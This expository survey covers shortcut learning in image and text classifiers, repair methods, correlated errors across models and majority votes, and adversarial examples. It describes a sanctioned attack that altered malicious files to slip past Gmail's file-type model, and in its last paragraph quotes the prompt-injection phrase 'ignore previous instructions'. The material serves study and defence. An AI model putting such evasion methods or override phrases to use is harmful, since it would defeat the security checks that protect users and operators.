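| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 4.8% to 75.6% |
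| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 14.3% to 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 32.6% to 81.0% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 36.2% to 88.3% |

All five methods helped on average, but none was reliable. CFKD gave the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests, yet on one version of Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the medical expertise to judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

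The comparison also favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused pictures from the original training. In most tests it had only 32 pictures, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there were few errors to learn from. On Follicles it had 372 pictures, 93 from each group, and achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%. Group DRO was also applied to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

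### When group labels are scarce

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated their tests with labels from SpRAy, a technique that Lapuschkin and colleagues developed. SpRAy groups the heatmaps of a model's decisions by similarity, so pictures on which the model used the same cue should end up together.

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine tests. The labels were almost perfect on Squares. On one version of CelebA Smiling, only six of the 30 non-smiling faces it marked as exceptions really were. On CelebA Blond, it sorted the portraits by background colour instead of sex. Automatic sorting almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to mark the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. The corrections were generally weaker with these labels. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on CelebA Smiling dropped from 32.6% to 12.6%.

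Scarce exceptions also make it hard to choose between corrected models. If a group has only two validation pictures, a model that classifies half of the group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both pictures right. Among 20 such models with independent results, at least one will almost certainly get both right, and developers may then choose it because its worst-group accuracy looks higher than it is.

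Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, measured how much Just Train Twice depends on labelled validation examples. The method's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7%, but when they chose its settings without group labels, it reached only 71.2%, slightly above the 69.1% they measured for ordinary training. On the other two datasets it did worse than ordinary training, with 48.3% against 57.6% on CelebA and 67.2% against 93.3% on a registry of heart patients. Trying to remove a shortcut can therefore greatly reduce accuracy for the worst-off group if nobody can check the results by group.

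Gourabathina and colleagues proposed a more cautious repair, called MARLA. It gives more weight to held-out examples for which an ordinary model gives the right answer a low probability. It then finds a few directions in the network's features along which these examples differ most, and corrects the model's scores only along those directions. Without group labels, it reached 90.1% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. Retraining the whole last layer gave 82.0% on Waterbirds. Like last-layer retraining, MARLA cannot supply a feature that the network has not learned.

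Developers may also know about some groups but not others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when group DRO leaves out a group, the resulting model can do worse on that group than a model trained in the ordinary way. If the port's developers balanced their pictures for vests but had not noticed that most staff also wear yellow helmets, the new model might rely more on helmets. Partial knowledge can still help. On CivilComments, when developers could use labels for only one group of people, such as Muslims, group DRO scored 63% to 67% on the worst of all groups, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

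### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts in programs that classify text. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
2. The system checks whether each pattern is statistically related to a category, and repeats the check on separate examples.
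3. It tests whether the classifier actually uses the pattern. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and another checks the rewriting. If the classifier's probability for the associated category drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. The confirmed patterns divide the training data into groups, which developers can use for retraining.

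The third stage matters because a model may not use a pattern in its data as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in MultiNLI. The classifier BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, which was trained more thoroughly, used six. In one of the patterns most strongly related to a category, one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no", but neither classifier used it.

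Film reviews provided a check on the method. Words such as "wonderful" are closely related to a positive verdict, but they also help make a review positive. If an edit removes such a word and keeps the review just as positive, a sound classifier should hardly change its answer. UNMASK tested 13 patterns in two collections of reviews and correctly reported none as shortcuts.

On CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight groups of people that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with the groups UNMASK found raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published result of 70.1% using hand-made labels. So in this case a computer could replace the people who label the groups.

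The best way to retrain depended on the task. On HANS, a test in which two sentences share many words but one often does not follow from the other, last-layer retraining was no better than ordinary training. The best method combined BERT with a small model that used only the shortcuts, so that learning them did less to reduce the training error. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from about 52%, close to guessing, to 65%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

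Removing a shortcut can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Ravuru and Srivastava used this combined method on CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns led to fewer false alarms than simple word lists did on harmless comments that mentioned a group, but to more missed toxic comments about the same group. In a security system, this could let more attacks through even if the model relied less on the shortcut.

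UNMASK finds only shortcuts that can be expressed as a short test of the text. It misses patterns in topic or style, and it doesn't work on pictures. Its rewriting is also imperfect, since only 94 of 100 accepted edits in an audit kept the correct answer.

### New errors after an update

A retrained model may misclassify inputs that its predecessor got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these errors "negative flips". An update can produce many of them even when it improves average accuracy.

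Suppose the old model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 inputs and the new one on 400. If the new model corrects 100 errors and changes nothing else, there are no negative flips. But if the two models' errors are independent, the new model is wrong on 4% of the 9,500 inputs that the old one got right, which makes 380 negative flips, against 480 corrections. The new model's error rate is 4% in both cases, but in the second it makes errors on 380 people whom the old model handled correctly.

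An updated model can make negative flips, which are errors on examples that the old model got right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that this can happen because training reduces the overall probability of error without constraining what the model does on any particular example. An update can also make an input easier to manipulate. Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right, so the new model can still avoid the old one's mistakes.

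An update can also bring back an error that an earlier one fixed. Ordinary tests may not reveal this. If a test set of 10,000 pictures includes 20 known failures, the return of all 20 lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which a small improvement elsewhere would hide. Developers should therefore keep old failures as a separate, permanent test set and run every new version on it before release. This is especially important in security systems, because an attacker who knows an old weakness can easily try it again after each update.

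These examples should stay out of the training data, because a model trained on them could pass the test by memorising them. The ordinary network in the Waterbirds experiment classified all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land correctly but still did poorly on new exceptions. Developers can train on other examples of the same kind instead, and add newly collected ones to the test set so that it doesn't become too familiar.

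### What removal costs

The table compares ordinary training with some of the more successful repairs:

| Collection and repair | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO with a strong penalty | 97.3% → 96.6% | 60.0% → 84.6% |
| CelebA, group DRO with a strong penalty | 94.8% → 93.5% | 41.1% → 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO with early stopping | 82.5% → 81.4% | 65.7% → 77.7% |
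| CivilComments, last-layer retraining with UNMASK's groups | 92.6% → 91.0% | 59.0% → 71.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), MARLA | 88.6% → 79.6% | 41.7% → 75.3% |

In four of the five cases, the repair lowered average accuracy by less than two points. Just Train Twice lowered it by 4.2 points on average, and the X-ray repair lowered it by nine. The X-ray repair raised the worst group's accuracy by 34 points, but a hospital that cared mainly about the total number of errors would be worse off with it.

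We should expect some loss of average accuracy, because shortcuts help on ordinary tests. Suppose the port replaced the vest rule with a badge rule that correctly classified 93% of the people in every group. Average accuracy would fall from 95% to 93%, while worst-group accuracy would rise from 0% to 93%. If every outsider then put on a vest, the badge rule's accuracy would stay at 93%, while the vest rule's would fall to 76%.

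Retraining works best when developers can name the shortcut, have at least dozens of exceptions to it, and start from a network that already detects the right feature. Waterbirds meets all three conditions. In the reproducibility study, CelebA Blond had only eight exceptions per group, and its shortcut was made up of many facial features. No method classified more than 68% of the worst group correctly. Even the successful repairs in the table only reduced the shortcut's effect, leaving between 13% and 28% of the worst group misclassified.

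## Whether a second model catches the first one's errors

Even the successful repairs in the last section left 13% to 28% of the worst group misclassified. An operator might instead keep the model and add a second one to check its answers. The second model can only help on inputs it gets right, so its value depends on how often both models fail on the same inputs.

### Measuring shared errors

Error consistency, κ, compares how often two systems agree with how often their accuracies alone would make them agree:

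κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two systems agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they are expected to agree on a fraction p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of inputs. κ, which compares the observed agreement with this expected value, is 0 when the errors are independent, 1 when both systems fail on exactly the same inputs, and negative when each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

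Suppose two systems are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of inputs, and the expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If κ is 0.6, the observed agreement is 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.095 = 96.2%. The systems then disagree on 3.8% of inputs, and each is wrong on half of these, or 1.9% of inputs. The other 3.1% of inputs that each system gets wrong are errors they share. The second system therefore catches 38% of the first system's errors, compared with 95% if the errors were independent.

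*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate systems, as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, the overlap is again 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.25% = 3.1%.

They also warn that κ is hard to interpret when the two systems' accuracies differ. If one system is wrong on 5% of inputs and the other on 1%, κ cannot exceed 0.32, even if the weaker system repeats every error of the better one. Estimates of κ from small tests are also unreliable. With 400 test inputs, the 95% confidence interval is at least about 0.2 wide, and widest for systems that are almost always right.

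An operator without correct labels sees only that the two systems disagree on 3.8% of inputs. Someone who assumed that their errors were independent would conclude that each is wrong on 1.9% of inputs and both on 0.04%, when the true figures are 5% and 3.1%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating errors from agreement usually assume independence, and proposes counting the contradictions that two models share. For example, two face recognition systems might both match photograph A to B and B to C, but not A to C. At least one of these three answers must be wrong, so the systems share at least one error. The count gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because those that are consistent with each other produce no contradiction.

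κ also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. This makes no difference with two categories, but with more, two systems can be wrong in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that different wrong answers reveal a failure, while identical ones let it go unnoticed.

### Image networks and people

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen image networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's errors did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and have 121 and 18 layers. If two systems with 5% error had this κ, they would both be wrong on 4.0% of inputs, and each would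 catch only about a fifth of the other's errors.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. All the standard networks had learned from ImageNet, so these results show how little a new design changes the errors when the training pictures stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues warned that combining such networks might help less than engineers hoped.

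Later models' errors are somewhat more like people's. In the LAION-C tests, Li and colleagues found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier collection of distorted pictures, grouping them by how difficult people found them. No model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

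Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately distorted pictures, but less human-like errors on severely distorted ones. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like errors. An operator who has measured how much two systems' errors overlap on clear pictures therefore cannot assume that the overlap will be the same on dark or blurred ones.

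### Commercial systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems, using results from a 2020 to 2022 audit. The audit covered three tasks, with three competing systems for each, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows four datasets of faces, in which the systems had to name an emotion, and one of spoken digits. The column for independent errors gives the product of the three systems' error rates.

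| Collection | Error of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |

On these collections, between 42% and 67% of the best system's errors were on inputs that both competitors also got wrong.

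Some of the overlap may arise because some inputs are harder than others. In FER+, where ten people labelled each face, shared failures were more common when the labellers disagreed. But the systems also failed together on faces that nearly all labellers gave the same label. Toups and colleagues calculated that differences in difficulty could explain the overlap only if about a quarter of inputs were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Shared training data or components might explain the rest, but the companies disclosed too little about their systems for anyone to test this.

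Updates did little to remove the shared failures. When a system improved, inputs that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected. On one set of texts, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors that all three systems had made, but it also made 78 new errors on texts that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of shared failures did not change.

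Toups and colleagues also compared two models that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. A second opinion from the other model would therefore have protected patients with dark skin less than the average suggests. Two dermatologists who judged the same pictures made more overlapping errors than the models did, but the overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

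Another possible check is to alter the picture and submit it again, but this also works less well on shared errors. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how often a model kept a wrong answer after the picture was altered. In one of two test domains, the model kept it 61% of the time if at least three quarters of models from other families had given the same wrong answer, and 27% if at most a quarter had. In the other domain, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison does not account for the model's confidence, and some of the widely shared "errors" may be correct answers to mislabelled pictures.

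### Language models and majority votes

The largest studies of shared errors come from language models that answer questions, so their figures may not carry over to image recognition. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets:

- 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random.
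- 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. The agreement was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices.
- 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Here too, the models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. But models from different companies could also make the same errors. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

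More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, rising to about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with similarly capable models from other developers.

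Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a weaker model's. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random.

A more accurate pair of models can be the better choice even if their errors overlap more. Two systems with 5% error each and a κ of 0.6 are both wrong on 3.1% of inputs, compared with 3.7% for two systems with 10% error each and a κ of 0.3. But if the weaker pair had a κ of 0.1, both would be wrong on only 1.9%. An operator therefore needs to know both the accuracy and the overlap.

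Kim and colleagues also tested how well one model grades another. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underestimated models better than itself, because it could not recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong.

A majority vote also fails to correct errors that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Among the models that got a given question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

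The vote beat eleven of the models. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the weakest model's vote counted as much as the best one's, so a vote among only the strongest might have done better. But weak models do not fully explain the result, because a majority vote of 15 models with 75% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively contain the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models also lacked the information needed for some of the hardest questions. Two of these concerned a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and adding more models would not have supplied it.

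### Monoculture

Researchers use the term monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. The usual worry is that one unexpected event will make every copy fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such an event, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

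In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to take the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. If it used its own evaluator instead, it might spot a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

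A small example shows how this can hurt both firms. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and errors in the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings further from the truth are less likely. Each firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

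| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both adopt it, each gets 1.236, down from 1.242. The loss is small, and a much more accurate algorithm would make both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which adopting the algorithm is each firm's best choice but leaves the two worse off overall.

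The theorem depends on competition for a limited number of candidates, so it does not apply directly to malware detection or face search. The incentive it describes may still arise there, because each buyer gains by choosing the most accurate product and has no reason to consider that, if the others choose it too, all their systems will fail on the same inputs.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared parts make systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share they would expect if the failures were independent. In one set of experiments, using data on German borrowers and on people in the US census, they trained several models either on the same people or on separate random samples from the same population. The two groups of models had almost identical error rates, but those trained on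 the same people generally had more failures in common. This difference shrank as the samples grew.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues used celebrity portraits to train models to detect earrings and necklaces. Models trained from scratch on the portraits failed on the same people most often, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected this of models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning peculiarities of the portrait collection.

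For both images and text, models also shared more failures when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. In each of these experiments, the models performed different tasks, such as predicting a person's income and whether they had health insurance. The results therefore show whether several models fail the same people, but not how well one model would catch another's errors on the same task.

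### The joint error of several models

Cohen and colleagues study the joint error, the probability that all k models are wrong on the same input x. If each model learns from its own independent sample, the joint error is q(x)^k (see the first section).

Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two such models are both wrong is E[q(x)²], which lies between (E[q(x)])² and E[q(x)]. If q(x) is 0.05 everywhere, both models are wrong on 0.25% of inputs. If q(x) is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, as with the vest rule, both are wrong on 5%. Training the models on separate data therefore does not make their errors independent if the training procedure fails on the same inputs every time.

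Developers often have only one dataset and train several models on it with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. This does little against errors that come from the dataset, but if an error comes from an unlucky seed, a model trained with another seed will probably avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for errors that come from the seed. It requires that q(x) be below one half and that the training procedure be replicable. This means that, with the same seed, two independent samples lead to the same answer on x with probability at least 1 − ρ. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, the joint error of k runs on the same data is then at most

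(2q(x) + √ρ)^k

The proof considers the answer that each seed usually gives on x. A seed whose usual answer is wrong fails on at least half of all samples, so at most a share 2q(x) of seeds have a wrong usual answer. On all but a share √ρ of samples, at most a share √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. On those samples, a single run is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q(x) + √ρ, and the runs use independent seeds.

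If q(x) is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, the limit for three runs is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Three models with separate samples would have a joint error of 0.0125%. Replicability also requires a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend giving each model its own data unless developers need replicability for another reason.

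The lower bound proved by Cohen and colleagues shows that, in the worst case, reducing the joint error to a level γ takes a sample larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). It is based on the example from the section on data, in which the sample misses a group of people. Reducing the chance of missing the group from 1% to 0.1% takes about 50% more people. Training more models on the original sample doesn't help, because it leaves that chance unchanged. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for inputs from a missing group, running several models gives "false security" without independent data.

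Models that share a pretrained network can also fail together because of it. Suppose one pretrained network in ten makes every model built on it fail on a particular face, and the other nine never do. Three models built on separately trained networks all fail on that face with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they share one network, the probability is 10%. This doesn't contradict the results with CLIP, because Bommasani and colleagues compared models that shared a foundation model with models that had none, rather than with models built on separate foundation models.

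### What makes a second check independent

Buying the second model from another company does not ensure that it will catch the first one's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns models that write and test software, attributes this to companies training on overlapping public data, adapting the same base models, and testing against the same benchmarks. It cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. In the Colombian test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers closer to those of Google's Gemini than to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the same model again is an even weaker check, since Hong and colleagues found that repeated runs often produced the same wrong answer.

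Training a second model on data from a different source can make its check more independent, if those data lack the same markers. In the invented port gate example, training it on pictures from another port, where visitors also have to wear vests, would make it more likely to learn something other than the vest rule.

A different sensor can help when the original one does not record the information needed. If two people look identical to an ordinary camera, every model that uses its pictures has the same minimum error, but a depth or infrared camera might distinguish them. None of the studies above measured the effect of adding a sensor, so this is an inference from the theory. Two cameras pointing at the same gate may still both fail when someone's face is covered.

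Evidence of a different kind offers the clearest separation. Suppose the port adds a badge reader, 2% of outsiders carry a stolen badge, and 2% of staff have forgotten theirs, whether or not they wear a vest. The results depend on how the gate combines the two checks:

| Rule for opening the gate | Outsiders let in (of 2,000) | Staff kept out (of 8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Vest only | 100 | 400 |
| Vest, and a second camera model that has learned the same rule | 100 | 400 |
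| Vest and badge | 2 | 552 |
| Vest or badge | 138 | 8 |

Requiring both a vest and a badge keeps out nearly all outsiders but also more staff, while accepting either lets in nearly all staff but also more outsiders. If the gate admitted people with both, turned away people with neither, and sent everyone else to a guard, the guard would see 680 people. The gate would wrongly admit only two outsiders and wrongly turn away only eight members of staff. These figures assume that vests and badges go missing independently, but a thief who takes a docker's jacket with the badge in its pocket passes both checks.

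Operators can measure how much the two systems' errors overlap by collecting inputs that the first system got wrong and counting how many the second gets right. If the second gets 38 out of 100 right, the true share is probably between about 29% and 48%. At a 5% error rate, an ordinary test of 400 inputs would contain only about 20 errors, too few for a useful estimate. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever either system changes, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, because an update can improve a system's accuracy and still add errors that the other system also makes.

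## Whether attackers can use errors that repeat

Ordinary tests measure the average error over typical inputs. Two systems that both fail on only 3% of those inputs may look safe, but an attacker can send only inputs from that 3%. For a system under attack, the worst error an attacker can cause matters more than the average.

### Average and worst-case error

Let L(x, y) be 1 if the system gives the wrong answer on an input x whose correct category is y, and 0 if it gives the right one. The average error is

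E[L(x, y)]

An attacker may be able to change x by some amount δ without changing what it really is, as when an outsider puts on a vest. If Δ(x) is the set of changes within the attacker's reach, including no change at all, the worst-case error is

E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y)]

The average error for outsiders at the invented port gate is 5%. The worst-case error is 100% if all of them can get a vest, but only 14.5% if just one in ten of those without a vest can get one. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the tester states what attackers can do.

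Attackers also need fewer attempts to exploit an error that repeats. Suppose a filter misses one malicious file in 1,000. If the misses were random, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for every file that got through. If the filter always misses the same files, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to find one, and can then send it to every customer who uses that filter.

### Features that tiny changes can reverse

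Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a recognition system give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them work because models rely on features that predict the category well but that small changes to the image can reverse.

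With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f counts as useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is also robust if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is positive, meaning that it still points to the right category on average after the worst change δ an attacker can make. Suppose a feature has the value 0.1 for every cat (+1) and −0.1 for every dog (−1). It separates them perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can reverse every answer. A feature with values of 5 and −5 would still have the right sign after the same shift.

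To test whether such fragile features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category, and then labelled it with that category. To a person, all the new labels look wrong, with obvious dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

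The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a stricter version, all pictures of one category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible features would have learned to give wrong answers. The network trained on these labels was still right 43.7% of the time. The fragile features must therefore have contained information about the categories.

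This helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another. If fragile features are part of the data, models trained separately will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses those features will mislead all of these models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. Changes prepared for the original network most often misled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. The shared errors described in the previous section can therefore extend to inputs an attacker constructs.

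### Objections and later evidence

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples have a different cause. An ordinary attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the network it was designed for and 52.1% on a newly trained copy. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that succeeded 98.6% of the time on the first network but only 0.8% on a new copy. A network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about the true categories.

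Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish black pictures from white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The task has no fragile features, yet a tiny change to almost any picture could reverse the network's answer. The network became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels, and stopping the training early prevented this.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that fragile features cause every adversarial example. If these features cause some of them, fixing the other faults will not solve the problem. Ilyas and colleagues also noted that Nakkiran's examples failed to carry over to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, as their explanation predicts.

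Gabriel Goh raised another objection in *Robust Feature Leakage*, that some information from robust features could have leaked into the altered pictures and helped the new network. Such leakage can account for a small part of the 63.3%, but not for the result of the stricter version, in which the robust features pointed to the wrong category.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines the fragile features under several kinds of training, not just classification, and questions how general they are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, and separates examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of model weights. Retraining may remove such a blind spot, and a separately trained second model will probably not share it, but neither step is a reliable remedy for a fragile feature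 that both models learn from the data.

### A case from Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail against an attack that carries over between models. Gmail used a model to identify an attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. With Google's permission, the researchers slightly altered malicious files so that the model misidentified their type. One of these files passed through the whole system and reached an account the researchers controlled.

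Replacing the model with a retrained copy gave only partial protection. With the same amount of alteration, files designed to mislead one copy succeeded 90% of the time against that copy and 35% of the time against another. A better-equipped attacker could raise the 35% figure considerably. Google has since deployed a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. In tests, even an attacker with large resources who made more extensive changes succeeded against this defence only about 20% of the time.

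### Why a model is hard to patch

Engineers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, contrasts the regular "Patch Tuesday" updates of companies such as Microsoft with the lack of clear guidelines for repairing a model after an attack. A model's behaviour comes from millions of parameters, and no single parameter contains the fault.

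Evtimov, Cui and colleagues describe a second difficulty in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They had full access to a machine-learning product used by millions of people, and observed that other programs had come to depend on the model's outputs. A program that compares new scores with stored ones, for example, can't simply switch to a new model whose scores have a different distribution. The operator has to run the old version alongside the new one until there is enough new data, so known weaknesses can persist for a long time.

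Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the model unchanged and adding checks around it, which engineers can replace much faster than the model. One check rejects invalid inputs, such as a recorded voice in a system that should obey only a live speaker. Another compares successive frames of a video. In their experiments, a vision model's answer varied from frame to frame when it was shown physical objects designed to mislead it, and the operator can treat this variation as a warning.

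The checks also have weaknesses. A program that detects recorded voices may be a trained model, usually with less training data than the model it protects. Evtimov and colleagues compare a standard collection of 18,000 recordings for detecting fake voices with one of more than 65,000 for recognising spoken words. They also found that many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If the first model fails to stop an invalid input, every later model must process input it was not designed for, and improving the accuracy of each model would not fix this.

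### The weakness in MITRE's catalogue

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that developers use to classify security faults. Its entry *CWE-1039* has covered recognition systems since 2018, with the current version dating from October 2026. The entry applies to products that recognise complex inputs, such as images or sound, but do not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has modified or constructed to produce a wrong answer.

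The definition treats the missing safeguard as a fault of the whole product, even if the model performs as well as its developers promised. According to the entry, an attacker could gain excessive access rights, disrupt the service or expose information about the training data. One of its examples is a biometric login that accepted manipulated data. Evtimov and colleagues also cite research in which specially designed glasses frames misled face recognition.

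MITRE suggests many remedies, including training on adversarial examples, combining several models, giving users less detailed scores, and passing a case to a person when the model's confidence is unusually high or low. But several models may share an error, and a model that follows a shortcut can be confidently wrong, as earlier sections explained. MITRE lists no narrower entries under this one, and says this might reflect a lack of research on classifying such weaknesses. The entry is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which remedy works.

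### False alarms as a security cost

A system that blocks too much can also fail at security, because it stops legitimate work and may lead users to switch it off. A shortcut can cause this in filters against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to a language model in text the model will read, such as an email. Many attacks contain phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so a filter can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

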